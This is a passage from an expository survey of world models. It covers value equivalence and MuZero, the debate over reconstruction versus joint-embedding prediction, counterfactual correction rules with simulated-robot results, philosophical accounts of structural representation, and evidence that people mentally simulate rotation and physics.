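Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of value-equivalent models. A transition table for five cells and two commands contains 40 free numbers. They proved that at most 5 × (10 − mk) of these stay free, where m is the number of independent policies and k the number of independent functions. With two policies, such as "always left" and "always right", and three functions, at most 20 stay free. With the same two policies and five functions, none do, so only the true table is left. They also showed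 that when a model is too small to be exact, the version that best predicts transitions may not be value equivalent, even though another model of the same size is.

Researchers have used the principle to explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program. According to the survey *World Models*, MuZero performed at a superhuman level in several domains without access to their explicit rules. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) describes how MuZero learns to predict future rewards, values and actions. It chooses moves by searching possible sequences of actions in its learned model, and the search results become new training targets for the value and the policy. The model's state is a list of numbers, and training doesn't require them to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or screen.

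An agent with such a model can estimate how well a line of play will go, but it may be unable to predict what the position will look like. The model may also be no help with a new goal. Suppose the corridor has a lamp whose colour never affected charging, and the robot's designers now reward the robot for stopping when the lamp is blue. The model may still represent the colour, but nothing in its training favoured keeping it. If the model doesn't represent the colour, the robot has to learn again by interacting with the real corridor, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

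Jinke He and colleagues (2023) found in *What model does MuZero learn?* that, even when the task stays the same, MuZero's model generalises poorly when used to evaluate policies it has not met in training. This limits how far planning can improve the policy. The learned policy reduces the problem by steering the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. Good play is therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate about actions the program seldom considers.

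### Whether a model should reconstruct what it observes

Designers often don't know what tasks an agent will face, so they need to train its model without relying on reward. They commonly train it to predict or reconstruct observations, such as camera images. In a 2022 paper, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued for predicting in an abstract space instead. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A predictor estimates the next embedding from the current one and the action. Training compares this estimate with the embedding of the actual next image, so the model never has to produce an image. LeCun called this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

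In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team reports and answers LeCun's argument against reconstruction. LeCun argues that reconstruction is never the right objective, because it wastes the model's capacity on details of light and texture that don't matter. If a robot is moving through a corridor with flickering lights and patterned wallpaper, a model that must reproduce every pixel has to use much of its capacity on them, although neither affects where the robot goes.

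The Shanghai team accepts that exact pixels should not be the ultimate goal, but replies that reconstruction is a good way to trace what a compressed representation has failed to preserve. If a decoder trained on the robot's embeddings draws the corridor but cannot place the robot on the correct side of it, the encoder has probably lost that information. Prediction error in the abstract space would not reveal the loss, because the folded corridor predicts its own states perfectly, as does Ashby's one-state machine. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would make prediction perfect but useless, so designers of joint-embedding models need a way to prevent this.

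The two positions are closer than they sound, because a designer can train a model without reconstruction and fit a decoder afterwards to check what the model contains. However, a poor picture may come from the decoder rather than the model, and a missing detail is a defect only if somebody will ask about it. For example, someone who only wants to know the time to the nearest post doesn't need the side of the corridor. The Shanghai team itself says that only testing can settle how much reconstruction matters for world models.

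### Three kinds of question

The questions so far have been about the next state, the value of an action, or the look of the next image. Questions can also differ in how they treat the action. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) separates three cases. A prediction concerns what will happen if the agent carries on as usual. An intervention concerns what will happen if someone sets the action from outside. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular past event if the action had been different and everything else had been the same.

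In the corridor example, the first two questions can have different answers. Suppose the floor is slippery one time in five, and the robot's moves fail whenever it is. A human operator can hear when the floor is slippery, and commands "move right" only when it is not. Every attempt to move right in the operator's log succeeds, so a model fitted to the log will correctly predict that the operator's next attempt will too. But if someone orders a move right at a random moment, it will succeed with probability 0.8. A model can learn the effect of an intervention from the log only if the log includes that action and the logged actions depended only on information available to the model and independent chance.

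Now suppose the robot was in cell 3, tried to move right and failed. Where would it be if it had tried to move left instead? The answer depends on why the move right failed, which the transition table doesn't record. The table only gives a probability of 0.8 that a new attempt to move left would reach cell 2. If the floor was too slippery for the wheels to grip in either direction, the robot would have stayed in cell 3. Suppose instead that draughts cause the failures. One draught stops any move right one time in five, another stops any move left one time in five, and the two never occur together. Then the move left would certainly have succeeded. Both mechanisms produce the probabilities in the table, so the transition function can't distinguish them, although it was enough for every earlier question about the corridor.

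### Why experiments cannot settle a counterfactual

*Counterfactual World Models* gives a simpler example of the same problem. Let U be a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. In two different worlds, action a produces the outcome Y(a) = U. Action a′ produces Y(a′) = U in the first world and Y(a′) = 1 − U in the second. Both actions produce outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both worlds, so an experimenter could try each action a million times and get the same statistics in either world. But if action a has just produced 0.9, then a′ would have produced 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

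For someone who doesn't know which of the two worlds this is, guessing 0.5 every time minimizes the worst-case average squared error. That error is 1/12, the same as without seeing the outcome of a. More data doesn't reduce it, because the data are the same in both worlds. Telling the worlds apart requires the outcomes of both actions for the same draw of U. A simulator can provide both by replaying the draw. Outside a simulator, an experimenter can get both only when the hidden disturbance lasts long enough to try both actions under it.

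A more detailed model doesn't solve the problem. Some generative models produce an outcome by drawing random noise and transforming it in a way that depends on the state and the action. Given an observed outcome, one can run the transformation backwards to find the noise, then reuse it under another action to get a counterfactual. The paper proves that training doesn't determine this counterfactual. Relabeling the noise separately for each action, for instance by replacing the noise U with 1 − U for a′ only, changes the counterfactuals but leaves every predicted distribution of outcomes the same. A model can therefore fit the data perfectly and still give the wrong counterfactual. The only exception is a system with no randomness.

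The missing information must come from outside the data, usually as an assumption about how the disturbance works. One such assumption is that the outcome is a single number that rises with the disturbance under every action. An event at the 90th percentile under action a would then also have been at the 90th percentile under action a′. This assumption rules out the second world and leaves the first, but no experiment on separate events can confirm it.

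### Correcting a prediction with the outcome

For many physical systems, *Counterfactual World Models* proposes a simple rule. Let μ(s, a) be the average next state that an ordinary world model predicts. After the agent takes action a and observes the outcome y, the estimate for another action a′ is

y + μ(s, a′) − μ(s, a)

Suppose an agent's model predicts that a boat heading north will travel 10 metres north, but a hidden current also carries it 2 metres east. To estimate where the boat would have gone if it had headed east, the agent adds this drift to the model's prediction for that heading. The model predicts 10 metres east, so the estimate is 12 metres east. This requires two predictions from the existing model and no further training.

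The rule is exact whenever the effects of the action and the disturbance add, and the paper proves that no other rule is exact in all such worlds. Real currents vary from place to place, so the drift depends a little on where the heading takes the boat. Over a short time h, the heading shifts the boat's position by an amount proportional to h, and the current acts on that shift for a time h, so their joint effect is proportional to h². The drift itself is proportional to h. The squared error, as a share of the variance that the disturbance causes, is therefore roughly proportional to h², so halving a short interval cuts this share to about a quarter. In the worst case, no method with the same information improves on this rate.

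The rule needs several conditions to hold, and most of them concern the physical system rather than the quality of the model.

| Condition | A case where it holds | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logged actions depended only on the model's input and independent chance | An autopilot steers by the model's camera, with some random variation | A skipper feels the current and steers against it |
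| The log covers the action in question | The rudder took random angles over its full range | The question is about a hard turn, and the autopilot never made one |
| The disturbance adds a force of its own | A gust pushes a drone | A worn motor delivers a fraction of each command |
| Nothing collides or reaches its limit | An arm moves freely through air | A pusher may or may not touch a block |
| The interval is short | The controller acts tens of times a second | The question covers a long stretch of time |
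| The input determines how the system responds | Several frames show a boat's velocity | One frame shows a fast-moving object |
| The coordinates don't fold | The sine of a vehicle's pitch, near level | The cosine of its pitch |

The last condition involves the same ambiguity as the folded corridor. Near level, the cosine of the pitch is the same whether the nose points up or down by a given angle, just as distance from the middle is the same on both sides of cell 3. An abstraction can therefore preserve enough to answer one question but make the correction fail for another.

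The paper tested the rule on simulated robots and vehicles, each with a hidden disturbance such as an error in a motor's target position. Encoders that other researchers had already trained turned camera images into embeddings for the models. A separate predictor, called a readout, converted the embeddings into positions and joint angles. The simulator replayed each event with other actions to produce the true counterfactuals, which were used only for scoring. The score is R², the share of the variation in the true outcomes that the estimates explain.

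On four of the simulators, the models scored 38 to 46% without the correction and 86 to 96% with it. A comparison predictor that had the true simulator but not the observed outcome scored only 49 to 51%. Using the observed outcome as the answer, without changing it for the new action, scored 7 to 44%. The gain disappeared when the experimenters shuffled the outcomes between events, so it came from information about the particular disturbance. On a fifth simulator, of an underwater vehicle, the corrected models scored 71 to 74% with the standard amount of data and 90 to 94% with sixteen times as much.

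These results are relevant to the dispute over reconstruction but don't settle it. An encoder trained to reconstruct hidden patches of images scored 85.6% on a simulated robot hand. All seven encoders in the study, some of which were trained by comparing embeddings, scored between 81 and 89%. The correction worked poorly when applied directly to pixels. Adding the difference between two average images to the observed image left a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat, when it should have shown the boat in a different place.

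Better counterfactuals also led to better choices in hindsight. After one event, a planner had to find the command that would have reached a given goal under the same disturbance. It succeeded in 35 to 69% of events with the correction and in 9 to 25% without it. A planner that had the true simulator but not the event's outcome succeeded in 14 to 23%. The correction helped at later steps only if the disturbance lasted. Over three steps with a constant fault, it raised success from 4 to 25% to 11 to 51%. With a new disturbance at each step, success changed by between −4 and 6 percentage points.

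### Where the correction fails

The rule can make an estimate worse when a robot's motors are worn. Suppose they deliver 80% of each command on average, but only 60% on this occasion. A command to go forward 10 centimetres moves the robot 6 centimetres instead of the predicted 8, and a command to go back 10 centimetres would have moved it back 6. The rule carries over the missing 2 centimetres as if something had pushed the robot backwards, so it estimates 10 centimetres back. The uncorrected prediction of 8 centimetres is closer to the true 6. In tests on the simulated hand with a fault of this kind, the corrected estimates after the readout scored about −12%, worse than always guessing the average, while the uncorrected models scored 41 to 42%.

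Slips in the corridor cause a similar problem because they cancel a command instead of adding to it. If the robot tries to move right from cell 3 and fails, the rule gives 3 + 2.2 − 3.8 = 1.4 as the cell it would have reached by trying to move left. The correct answer is cell 3 if a slippery floor caused the failure and cell 2 if a draught did.

The rule fails when objects collide, even if the predictions are perfect. In a task where a pusher moves a block, the correction scored between −44% and 6% for the block's velocity, even though the predictions were average outcomes from the simulator itself. Ignoring the observed outcome scored 20% to 39%. A better world model could not have helped, because the effect of changing the action depended on whether the disturbance had brought the pusher into contact with the block.

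*Counterfactual World Models* measures this dependence with a ratio, ρ, which is the variance across disturbances in the effect of changing the action, divided by the variance in the outcome under the new action. If the average predictions are perfect, the correction does better than ignoring the outcome exactly when ρ is below 1. For a simulated boat, ρ rose from almost zero to 0.49 as the eddies in the current shrank from 1,000 boat lengths to 1.25, because different headings then took the boat into different water. Making the current change faster over time had almost no effect on ρ, because every heading would have met the same current at the same moment.

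Calculating ρ requires the outcomes of two actions under the same disturbance, which ordinary logs don't contain. Logs can sometimes show signs that the correction may fail. For example, if larger commands produce more widely spread outcomes, the disturbance is probably scaling the commands. But the correction can also fail when the spreads are equal. If Y(a) = U and Y(a′) = 1 − U, both actions give the same spread, but ρ is 4, so applying the correction gives four times the squared error of ignoring the observed outcome.

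## What makes an inner structure a model for the agent that carries it

Minsky's definition of a model requires a user who wants answers about the target, such as a harbour master who consults a tide curve. Nobody inside the robot in the corridor consults its transition table. If we imagined a small reader in the circuits, we would have to explain how that reader understood the table, and putting a second reader inside the first would raise the same question again. So we need to explain what makes the table a model for the robot itself.

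Matching the corridor isn't enough to make the table a model for the robot. A robot has thousands of parts, and if we can choose any mapping, we can match almost any collection of them to the corridor.

### Why a match is not enough

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that we know little about the physical world beyond its structure, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that we would then know almost nothing about it, because in logic any set of pairs counts as a relation. If we take a cork, a key, a coin, a button and a nail from a drawer and stipulate that each "neighbours" the next in that list, the five objects have the same structure as the five cells of the corridor. The objects can be put in 120 orders, and each order gives the same neighbours as its reverse, so 60 relations among them match the corridor.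 Someone who learns only that such a relation exists has learned only how many objects there are. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

We can repair the claim by counting only relations that make a physical difference, such as one object touching another, but this requirement goes beyond structure. For an agent, it suggests that the relations that count are the ones some part of the agent responds to.

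The objects in the drawer don't change, but a model has to move from one state to the next. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam extended the problem to things that change. He argued that any ordinary object realises any finite automaton, a system with finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Suppose a robot starts in cell 3 of the corridor and moves right once a minute, and moves always succeed. Over four minutes, it occupies cells 3, 4, 5 and 5. During the same four minutes, light, heat and gravity keep altering a rock slightly, so it never returns to exactly the same physical state. We can map the rock's first state to cell 3, its second to cell 4, and its third and fourth to cell 5. Each step of the rock then matches a step of the robot, and a different mapping would make the rock match some other system.

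David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that such a mapping covers only the steps that occurred. The robot's run used three of the corridor's ten cell-command pairs. No state of the rock corresponds to cell 1, and the rock has no input for "move left". If a cloud had passed over in the second minute, the rock would have entered a state that the mapping leaves out. Chalmers required the mapping to hold also for transitions that did not occur. The homomorphism condition requires this too, because it covers every state and every action.

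Chalmers himself showed that this is still too easy for a system without inputs to satisfy. If the rock has a clock and a five-position dial attached, we can map successive minutes to cells 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 when the dial is at 1, to cells 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5 when it is at 2, and so on. The mapping then gives the right next cell for a robot that always moves right, whichever cell it starts from. But the clock only counts minutes, and whoever drew up the mapping worked out all the answers, just as the clerk did when setting the tide dial by hand.

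Chalmers therefore turned to systems whose states have several parts. Suppose the robot's state consists of its cell and its battery charge, and a low charge makes the wheels slip. A physical system that implements this needs one component for the cell and another for the charge, and a change in the charge component must alter what the cell component does next. Very few objects would meet these conditions by accident.

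An object that meets these conditions can still be useless to the agent. Suppose an engineer seals a working electronic simulator of the corridor inside the robot's casing, with no wires to the rest of the robot. The engineer could have used the simulator to predict the robot, but the robot behaves exactly as it would without the simulator.

### Four conditions on use

The sealed simulator has no effect on what the robot does. Philosophers call an inner structure a structural representation if it guides behaviour because its internal relations match relations in the target. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, sets four conditions: the structure must resemble the target in its relations, guide action, be usable when detached from the target, and belong to a mechanism that can detect its errors.

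One of his examples, which other philosophers devised, is a car that has to drive itself through an S-shaped track. The car has an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves forward, a rudder slides along the groove and turns the front wheels whenever it changes direction. The car gets through without touching the walls, although it has no sensor for them. The groove both resembles the track and steers the car.

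The steering wheel takes the place of Minsky's observer. Gładziejewski calls such a part a consumer. A consumer succeeds only if its actions suit conditions outside the mechanism, but it has causal contact only with the inner structure. The wheel doesn't have to understand the groove, so nothing else is needed to interpret the groove for it.

A structure can resemble its target and guide action without being a model of it. A key opens a lock only if their shapes correspond, but we wouldn't say the key represents the lock. Gładziejewski therefore adds the condition of detachment, which has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, neither the inner structure nor its consumer has causal contact with the target. The grooved car meets this condition, although the car as a whole is on the track whenever the groove is of use. In the strong form, the whole system can be out of contact with the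 target. The car would meet this condition if it also carried a miniature car and miniature tracks, and tried different grooves in them before setting off. This arrangement is very close to Craik's small-scale model, and prediction without interaction requires this strong form of detachment.

The condition about errors comes from the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who pointed out that no organism can step outside itself to compare its representation with the world, but it can register that an action has failed. If the car has the wrong groove for its track, it will crash. A bump sensor would let it detect that something was wrong, but the car as described has none, so it does not meet this condition. Gładziejewski thinks that anything meeting all four conditions is similar enough to familiar representations, such as maps, to count as one, though he does not offer the conditions as a definition.

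### Testing whether the match causes success

The second part of this account depends on the claim that an agent succeeds because its inner structure matches the target. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, make this claim testable. They use the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, on which X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention that changes X and nothing else would change Y. Here X is the degree of similarity between the inner structure and the target, and Y is how well the agent does. If the agent exploits the similarity, reducing that similarity should make the agent less successful.

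The agent's success depends on the similarity between its inner structure and the target, not on the structure alone. The corridor shows this, even though an experimenter can change the similarity only by changing the structure or the target. Suppose the robot starts in cell 3, has four attempts to reach the post in cell 5, and picks whichever command raises the cell number according to its table. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8. An experimenter can swap the two columns of the table, cross the wires to the motors so that each command moves the robot the other way, or do both. The robot's chances of reaching the post in each case are as follows.

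| | Motors wired normally | Motor wires crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 0.97 | 0 |
| Table with columns swapped | 0 | 0.97 |

Swapping the table's columns ruins the robot's chances of success when its wiring is normal and restores them when its wiring is crossed. The table's structure determines which command the robot issues, but whether that command works depends only on the match between the table and the corridor. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski make the same argument about a rat in a maze. Changing the rat's inner map will change its route, but one has to know the maze to tell whether the new route is better.

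Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's main biological case is the rat. Its hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, contains place cells, each of which tends to fire when the rat is in a particular area. Cells for nearby places tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity matches the layout of the surroundings. The two describe an experiment in which someone distorts this pattern by a chosen amount in a rat that has learned a maze. If the rat exploits the match, it should get worse at finding food as the distortion increases. That result would support their view, but they present the experiment as imagined, so it doesn't provide that evidence.

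They expect similarity to help only up to a point. A very detailed map takes time and resources to use, and a statistical model that fits its past data too closely predicts new cases worse. The experimenter must also fix the mapping before the test. Otherwise, someone could use Newman's freedom to choose a new mapping after each distortion, under which the map would be as similar to the maze as before.

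### Whether a detector is a model

A detector is a part that reliably enters a certain state when a certain condition holds. It gives an agent information about its present surroundings. Few people would call it a model, but several philosophers, including Morgan, Nirshberg and Shapiro, and Facchin, have argued that detectors meet the conditions for structural representation.

Artiga illustrates their argument with a nocturnal cricket whose hearing organs are sensitive to the ultrasound that hunting bats emit. Suppose one cell in such an organ is either on or off. It fires 50 times as fast when on as when off, and the ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise. The cell's two states map onto two states of the world, and the relation between the firing rates maps onto the relation between the sounds. The cricket escapes because the cell is on at the right times.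 It therefore seems to succeed by exploiting a structural match, although the cell works only as an alarm.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply with the example of a thermostat, in which a metal strip bends with the temperature and switches a furnace. Similar temperatures normally give similar shapes. But if the strip's shape at 33 °C were closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C, the thermostat would work just as well, provided each shape still switched the furnace correctly. The resemblance between the whole range of shapes and the whole range of temperatures therefore does not help the thermostat work, whereas a map would be useless if its towns were rearranged in this way.

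Models and detectors also differ in how they control behaviour. Someone who knows a route well can respond to each landmark on arrival, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. A stranger with satellite navigation follows instructions that depend on both the stored map and the position the device receives. A model changes according to its own rules, whereas a detector responds when its target, or something correlated with it, appears.

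### Artiga's five definitions

Artiga suspects that the two sides are talking about different things and distinguishes five definitions of a structural representation, each of which adds a requirement to the one before.

| | What the definition requires | A case that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A structural match explains how the system succeeds by using its inner states | The cricket's cell |
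| 2 | The system also uses the relations between those states | A bee's learned link between yellow and nectar |
| 3 | Some component responds to those relations | Neurons that fire in step to mark features of one object |
| 4 | The system performs varied mathematical operations on the states | An insect that compares a remembered view with the present one |
| 5 | The system can use the structure off-line | The rat's inner map |

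The cricket fails the second definition because it uses the cell's two states and not the ratio between their firing rates. If a drug made the cell fire 100 times as fast when on as when off, instead of 50 times, the cricket would escape as often as before. The same reasoning can exclude the map-like layout of the primary visual cortex, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. If this layout exists only to keep the connections between cells short, then moving the cells while preserving their connections would leave vision unchanged. The rat's place cells are not laid out as a map, because neighbouring cells are no more likely than others to stand for neighbouring places, but their joint activity may serve as one.

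The bee meets the second definition because the strength of its learned association has to correspond to a real link between colour and food. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink. Bees that learn to associate pink with nectar there will do badly once the paint is gone, while bees from a sunflower field will keep finding food. But such learning may consist of little more than two connected detectors. The third definition probably excludes it, since nothing else in the bee has to respond to the strength of the connection.

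In the third case, the relation between neurons has only one meaning. If one cell responds to yellow and another to roundness, their synchronized firing would mean that a single object is both yellow and round. This hypothesis about the brain remains uncertain. The fourth definition requires more varied operations. An insect that has found food may store a view of the place and later move to reduce the difference between that view and what it sees. Researchers disagree about how bees calculate the difference, but the proposals involve operations such as averaging and subtracting.

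The insect still needs a present view to compare with the stored one, whereas the fifth definition requires the system to work without such input. Before a rat runs along a track, its place cells sometimes fire in the same order as they will during the run. Artiga supposes, for the sake of the example, that the rat compares several such sequences and picks the shortest. The match between sequence and path would then let the rat compare routes before taking any.

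Artiga doubts that the match is what makes the rat's case a clear one of representation. The cricket's cell depends on a match too, at least in the weak sense of the first definition, and most philosophers regard it as a marginal case at best. The rat's case also involves off-line use. There is an independent reason to think this matters, because it is very hard to explain how an animal deals with something absent without supposing that something inside it stands in for the thing. So the added conditions, rather than the match, may explain why the rat's case is clear. Artiga also doubts that these conditions naturally occur together. An animal's daily clock can keep time for days without outside light, so it works off-line even though it may be only a detector of the time of day.

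This criticism is about what counts as a representation. Artiga accepts that structural matches help to cause success. An agent predicting an absent system needs off-line use to get any answer, and the match makes that answer right. For example, a daily clock with a natural period of 24.5 hours would still run in permanent darkness, but after four days it would be two hours late.

### Four things called structural representation

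Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, also thinks the dispute has suffered from changes of subject. He separates four ideas:

- In a structural map, a single inner item resembles its target through relations among its own parts, as a map of Europe does.
- In a structural simulation, the steps of a computation correspond to changes in the target.
- In a structural space, the range of states a graded detector can take corresponds to the range of conditions it detects, as with a thermometer.
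- In structural dynamics, a detector changes at the same times as its target, as the sensor on a garage door does.

Detectors qualify under the last two ideas but not the first two. Facchin argued in 2021 that detectors could be structural maps, but he now withdraws that claim because no single state of a detector resembles its target.

When the robot runs its table, the table is a structural simulation. A simulation can run ahead of the events it represents, whereas a garage-door sensor can't, because it has to keep the same timing as whatever it detects. Facchin notes that a simulation of evolution is useful because it takes less time than evolution.

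Models and detectors often work together, as in predictive processing, a theory on which the brain uses an inner model to predict its sensory input and corrects the model when the input differs from the prediction. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski take that inner model to be a structural representation. Facchin replies in *Are generative models structural representations?* that nobody has adequately shown that the model resembles its target in the required way. A system can predict its input well without an identifiable inner item whose parts correspond to things in the world, so researchers who study trained networks have to look for such correspondences by experiment.

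### Fitness for a purpose

Inferentialists hold that a model represents a target for a user if the user can draw useful inferences from it about the target, and they deny that resemblance makes something a representation. Pesonen's preprint *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling* applies this view to the mind. Anyone can put a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug on a table to show the relative positions of three Lithuanian cities. While they do, the pepper mill represents Kaunas, although it does not resemble the city and nobody could learn anything new about Kaunas by studying the mill.

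Like the pepper mill, scientific models often leave out much of the target and add things it doesn't have, sometimes to the point of being false as descriptions. Scientists devised the Ising model to study magnets, and later used versions of it for social questions such as how opinions form. Its equations alone don't determine whether it is about magnets or opinions. Pesonen concludes that we should ask whether a model is adequate for a given user and purpose, and that accuracy matters only as far as the purpose requires it.

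A person can decide that the pepper mill stands for Kaunas, but nobody makes such a decision inside a brain. If an inner interpreter made it, the problem of the reader would return. Pesonen replaces the decision with learning. An agent acquires a model by acting repeatedly in some kind of situation, and the model guides its actions there. Error is then a clash between what the agent observes and what it inferred from its model. The agent never compares the model with the world directly. If the clashes persist, it switches to another model or builds a new one.

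While both posts work, the errors in the earlier model with crossed moves from cell 3 don't make the robot any less successful at charging, so an inferentialist would count the model as adequate for that purpose. The interventionist test leads to a similar conclusion. Correcting the two wrong entries would make the model more like the corridor without improving the robot's success, so similarity in that respect doesn't affect the task. The structural account therefore also depends on a purpose, because success has to be judged relative to a task.

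The views differ once the post in cell 1 breaks and the robot begins to shuttle between cells 2 and 3. A structuralist can trace the failure to two entries in the model that were always wrong, which an engineer could have found by comparing the model with the corridor. An inferentialist can say that the model is inadequate for the new purpose, but needs something more to explain why. Pesonen concedes that a model is unlikely to support correct, non-trivial inferences unless it captures something important about its target, such as its causal structure. If so, similarity explains much of why a model works, even if it does not define representation.

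### Predicting a system that is absent

An agent with only detectors can sometimes act well towards something it has no contact with. Certain bacteria contain magnetic particles that respond to magnetic north. Swimming north reliably leads to water without oxygen, which suits these bacteria, so the particles guide them there. But the particles work only while a magnetic field is present, and they don't let the bacteria compare two routes before swimming.

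According to the structural account, an agent can predict an absent system because its inner structure changes by its own rules, which match the system's. The match can also support answers to questions that have never come up. A robot whose table is right about all ten pairs of cell and command can plan a route to either post, even if it has visited only one. On the inferentialist account, a record of successful charging at one post gives the robot reason to trust the table for charging there, but it needs further grounds before relying on the table for another purpose.

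Neither account gives the agent a way to notice a mistake while the system is absent. A car with a bump sensor detects an error in its groove only when it crashes, and the kind of agent Pesonen describes has to observe something before its model can conflict with the observation.

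## How a model is run in place of the system, and how its errors grow

While the robot is out of contact with the corridor, it can use only its table, which gives the result of a single move. To look several moves ahead, it predicts the cell it will reach after the first move, then applies the table to that predicted cell, and so on. Researchers call the resulting sequence of predicted states a rollout.

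### One run, step by step

Suppose the robot has to predict whether three attempts to move right will bring it to the post in cell 5. It first has to estimate where it is, and its sensor detects only posts. Say it started at the post in cell 5, tried to move left, found no post, tried again and still found none. The first reading shows that it moved to cell 4. The second attempt took it to cell 3 with probability 0.8 and otherwise left it in cell 4. Neither cell has a post, so the second reading can't show which cell the robot is in. The robot's estimate is therefore a set of probabilities, which *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls a belief. In learned models, an encoder often makes this estimate. The survey *World Models* describes the encoder as inferring a state from the history of observations and actions.

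To keep the arithmetic short, suppose an engineer now places the robot in cell 3. The robot gives that cell probability 1 in its model, applies the "move right" column of the table, and uses the resulting probabilities as the input for the next step.

| Attempts made | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.896 |

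The last entry is the 0.64 already in cell 5, which the wall keeps there, plus 0.8 of the 0.32 in cell 4. Decoding is easy here because the answer is the figure for cell 5, 0.896. If the robot had started from its own uncertain estimate, it would have had to average the answers for starting in cells 3 and 4, giving about 0.915.

This method tracks every state the system could be in, which is impossible for most systems. A tower of ten blocks can move in 60 independent ways, and no table could list its states. The usual alternative is Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times and draws a random number at each step to choose the next state. In the corridor, one run might follow the path 3, 4, 4, 5, and the share of runs that end in cell 5 estimates the probability of ending there. The standard error of this estimate is about three percentage points with a hundred runs and 0.3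 with ten thousand.

### Stepping and shortcuts

The robot could have found 0.896 without a rollout, by calculating the probability that at least two of the three attempts succeed. For n attempts, that probability is 1 − 0.2ⁿ − n × 0.8 × 0.2ⁿ⁻¹, so calculating it for a thousand attempts takes hardly more work than for three. The tide formula is the same kind of shortcut. With it, a clerk can directly calculate the height at a time next March, whereas the tide predictor has to turn through every tide in between.

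The corridor's formula works because every command is "move right", so only the number of successes matters. With mixed commands, the order matters too. If moves always succeed, "left, right, right, right" takes the robot from cell 3 to cell 5, but "right, right, right, left" takes it to cell 4, because the wall blocks the third move right.

For some systems, nobody knows a general shortcut for predicting a later state. Astronomers can calculate the positions of two bodies that attract each other by gravity for any date, but no practical formula covers three bodies in general, so astronomers calculate their motion one small step of time at a time. In a system called Rule 110, each cell in a row is black or white, and a fixed rule sets its next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete.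 If many processors working together could predict its distant states much faster than by computing every step in turn, they could also greatly speed up the solution of every problem that an ordinary computer solves in reasonable time, which most computer scientists doubt is possible. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop.

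### Evidence that people run such simulations

An observer who sees only the answers can't tell a rollout from a formula or a list of answers stored in advance. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (Davis and Marcus, 2015) gives the example of predicting the path of a pendulum bob after its string is cut. A person might step through the swing and the fall, or might use a formula for each, and both methods give the same path. The time people take is better evidence of which method they use, because a rollout takes longer the further ahead it has to predict.

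Davis and Marcus describe an experiment by Schwartz and Black (1996) that used this difference. People saw two meshed gears, one with a knob and the other with a groove, and had to say whether the knob would meet the groove. They could imagine the gears turning or compare two arcs on the rims. Schwartz and Black expected response times to rise in proportion to the angle of rotation when people imagined the turning, and to stay much the same when they compared arcs. The data largely agreed. Realistic drawings encouraged people to imagine the turning, while schematic ones encouraged them to compare arcs, so people seem able to use both methods.

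The best-known measurements of this kind come from an older study, *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971), in which eight adults were shown 1,600 pairs of drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, both objects had the same shape but differed in orientation by up to 180 degrees, in steps of 20. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so subjects could not rely on a distinctive feature to tell them apart. Subjects pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", and only 3.2% of their responses were wrong.

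When subjects correctly answered "same", their average time rose linearly with the angle, from about 1 second at 0 degrees to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. They took no longer when the object was turned in depth than when the drawing was turned on the page, even though turning the object in depth changes the drawing much more. They reported imagining one object turning until it lined up with the other. Shepard and Metzler put the average speed at roughly 60 degrees per second, which is at the fast end of what the individual times imply.

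The psychologists Just and Carpenter tracked people's eyes during a similar task and argued instead that larger angles take longer because people look back and forth between the pictures more often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation* explains that this doesn't fit experiments with only one picture. In 1973, Cooper and Shepard showed people a single tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. People again took longer when the tilt was larger, though the increase was less linear. People blind from birth show the effect too, presumably because they imagine turning the objects by touch.

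These results are good evidence that people pass through intermediate orientations. They are weaker evidence about prediction, because the person chooses the rotation and needs to know little about how objects behave.

In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) developed Craik's proposal into a testable model of how people predict things like whether a pile of blocks will fall. They suggested that people have something like a video game's physics engine, which moves objects by repeatedly calculating the scene's state a short time ahead. People would run it several times from slightly different starting points and combine the results.

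In their first experiment, 13 people saw 60 towers of ten blocks, six times each, and rated on a seven-point scale whether each tower would fall. The researchers ran a physics engine on the same towers. In each run they shifted the blocks at random, typically by a fifth of a block's shorter side, to represent the limits of eyesight. They also added a random force about as strong as a light tap. They took the average share of blocks that fell as the model's prediction.

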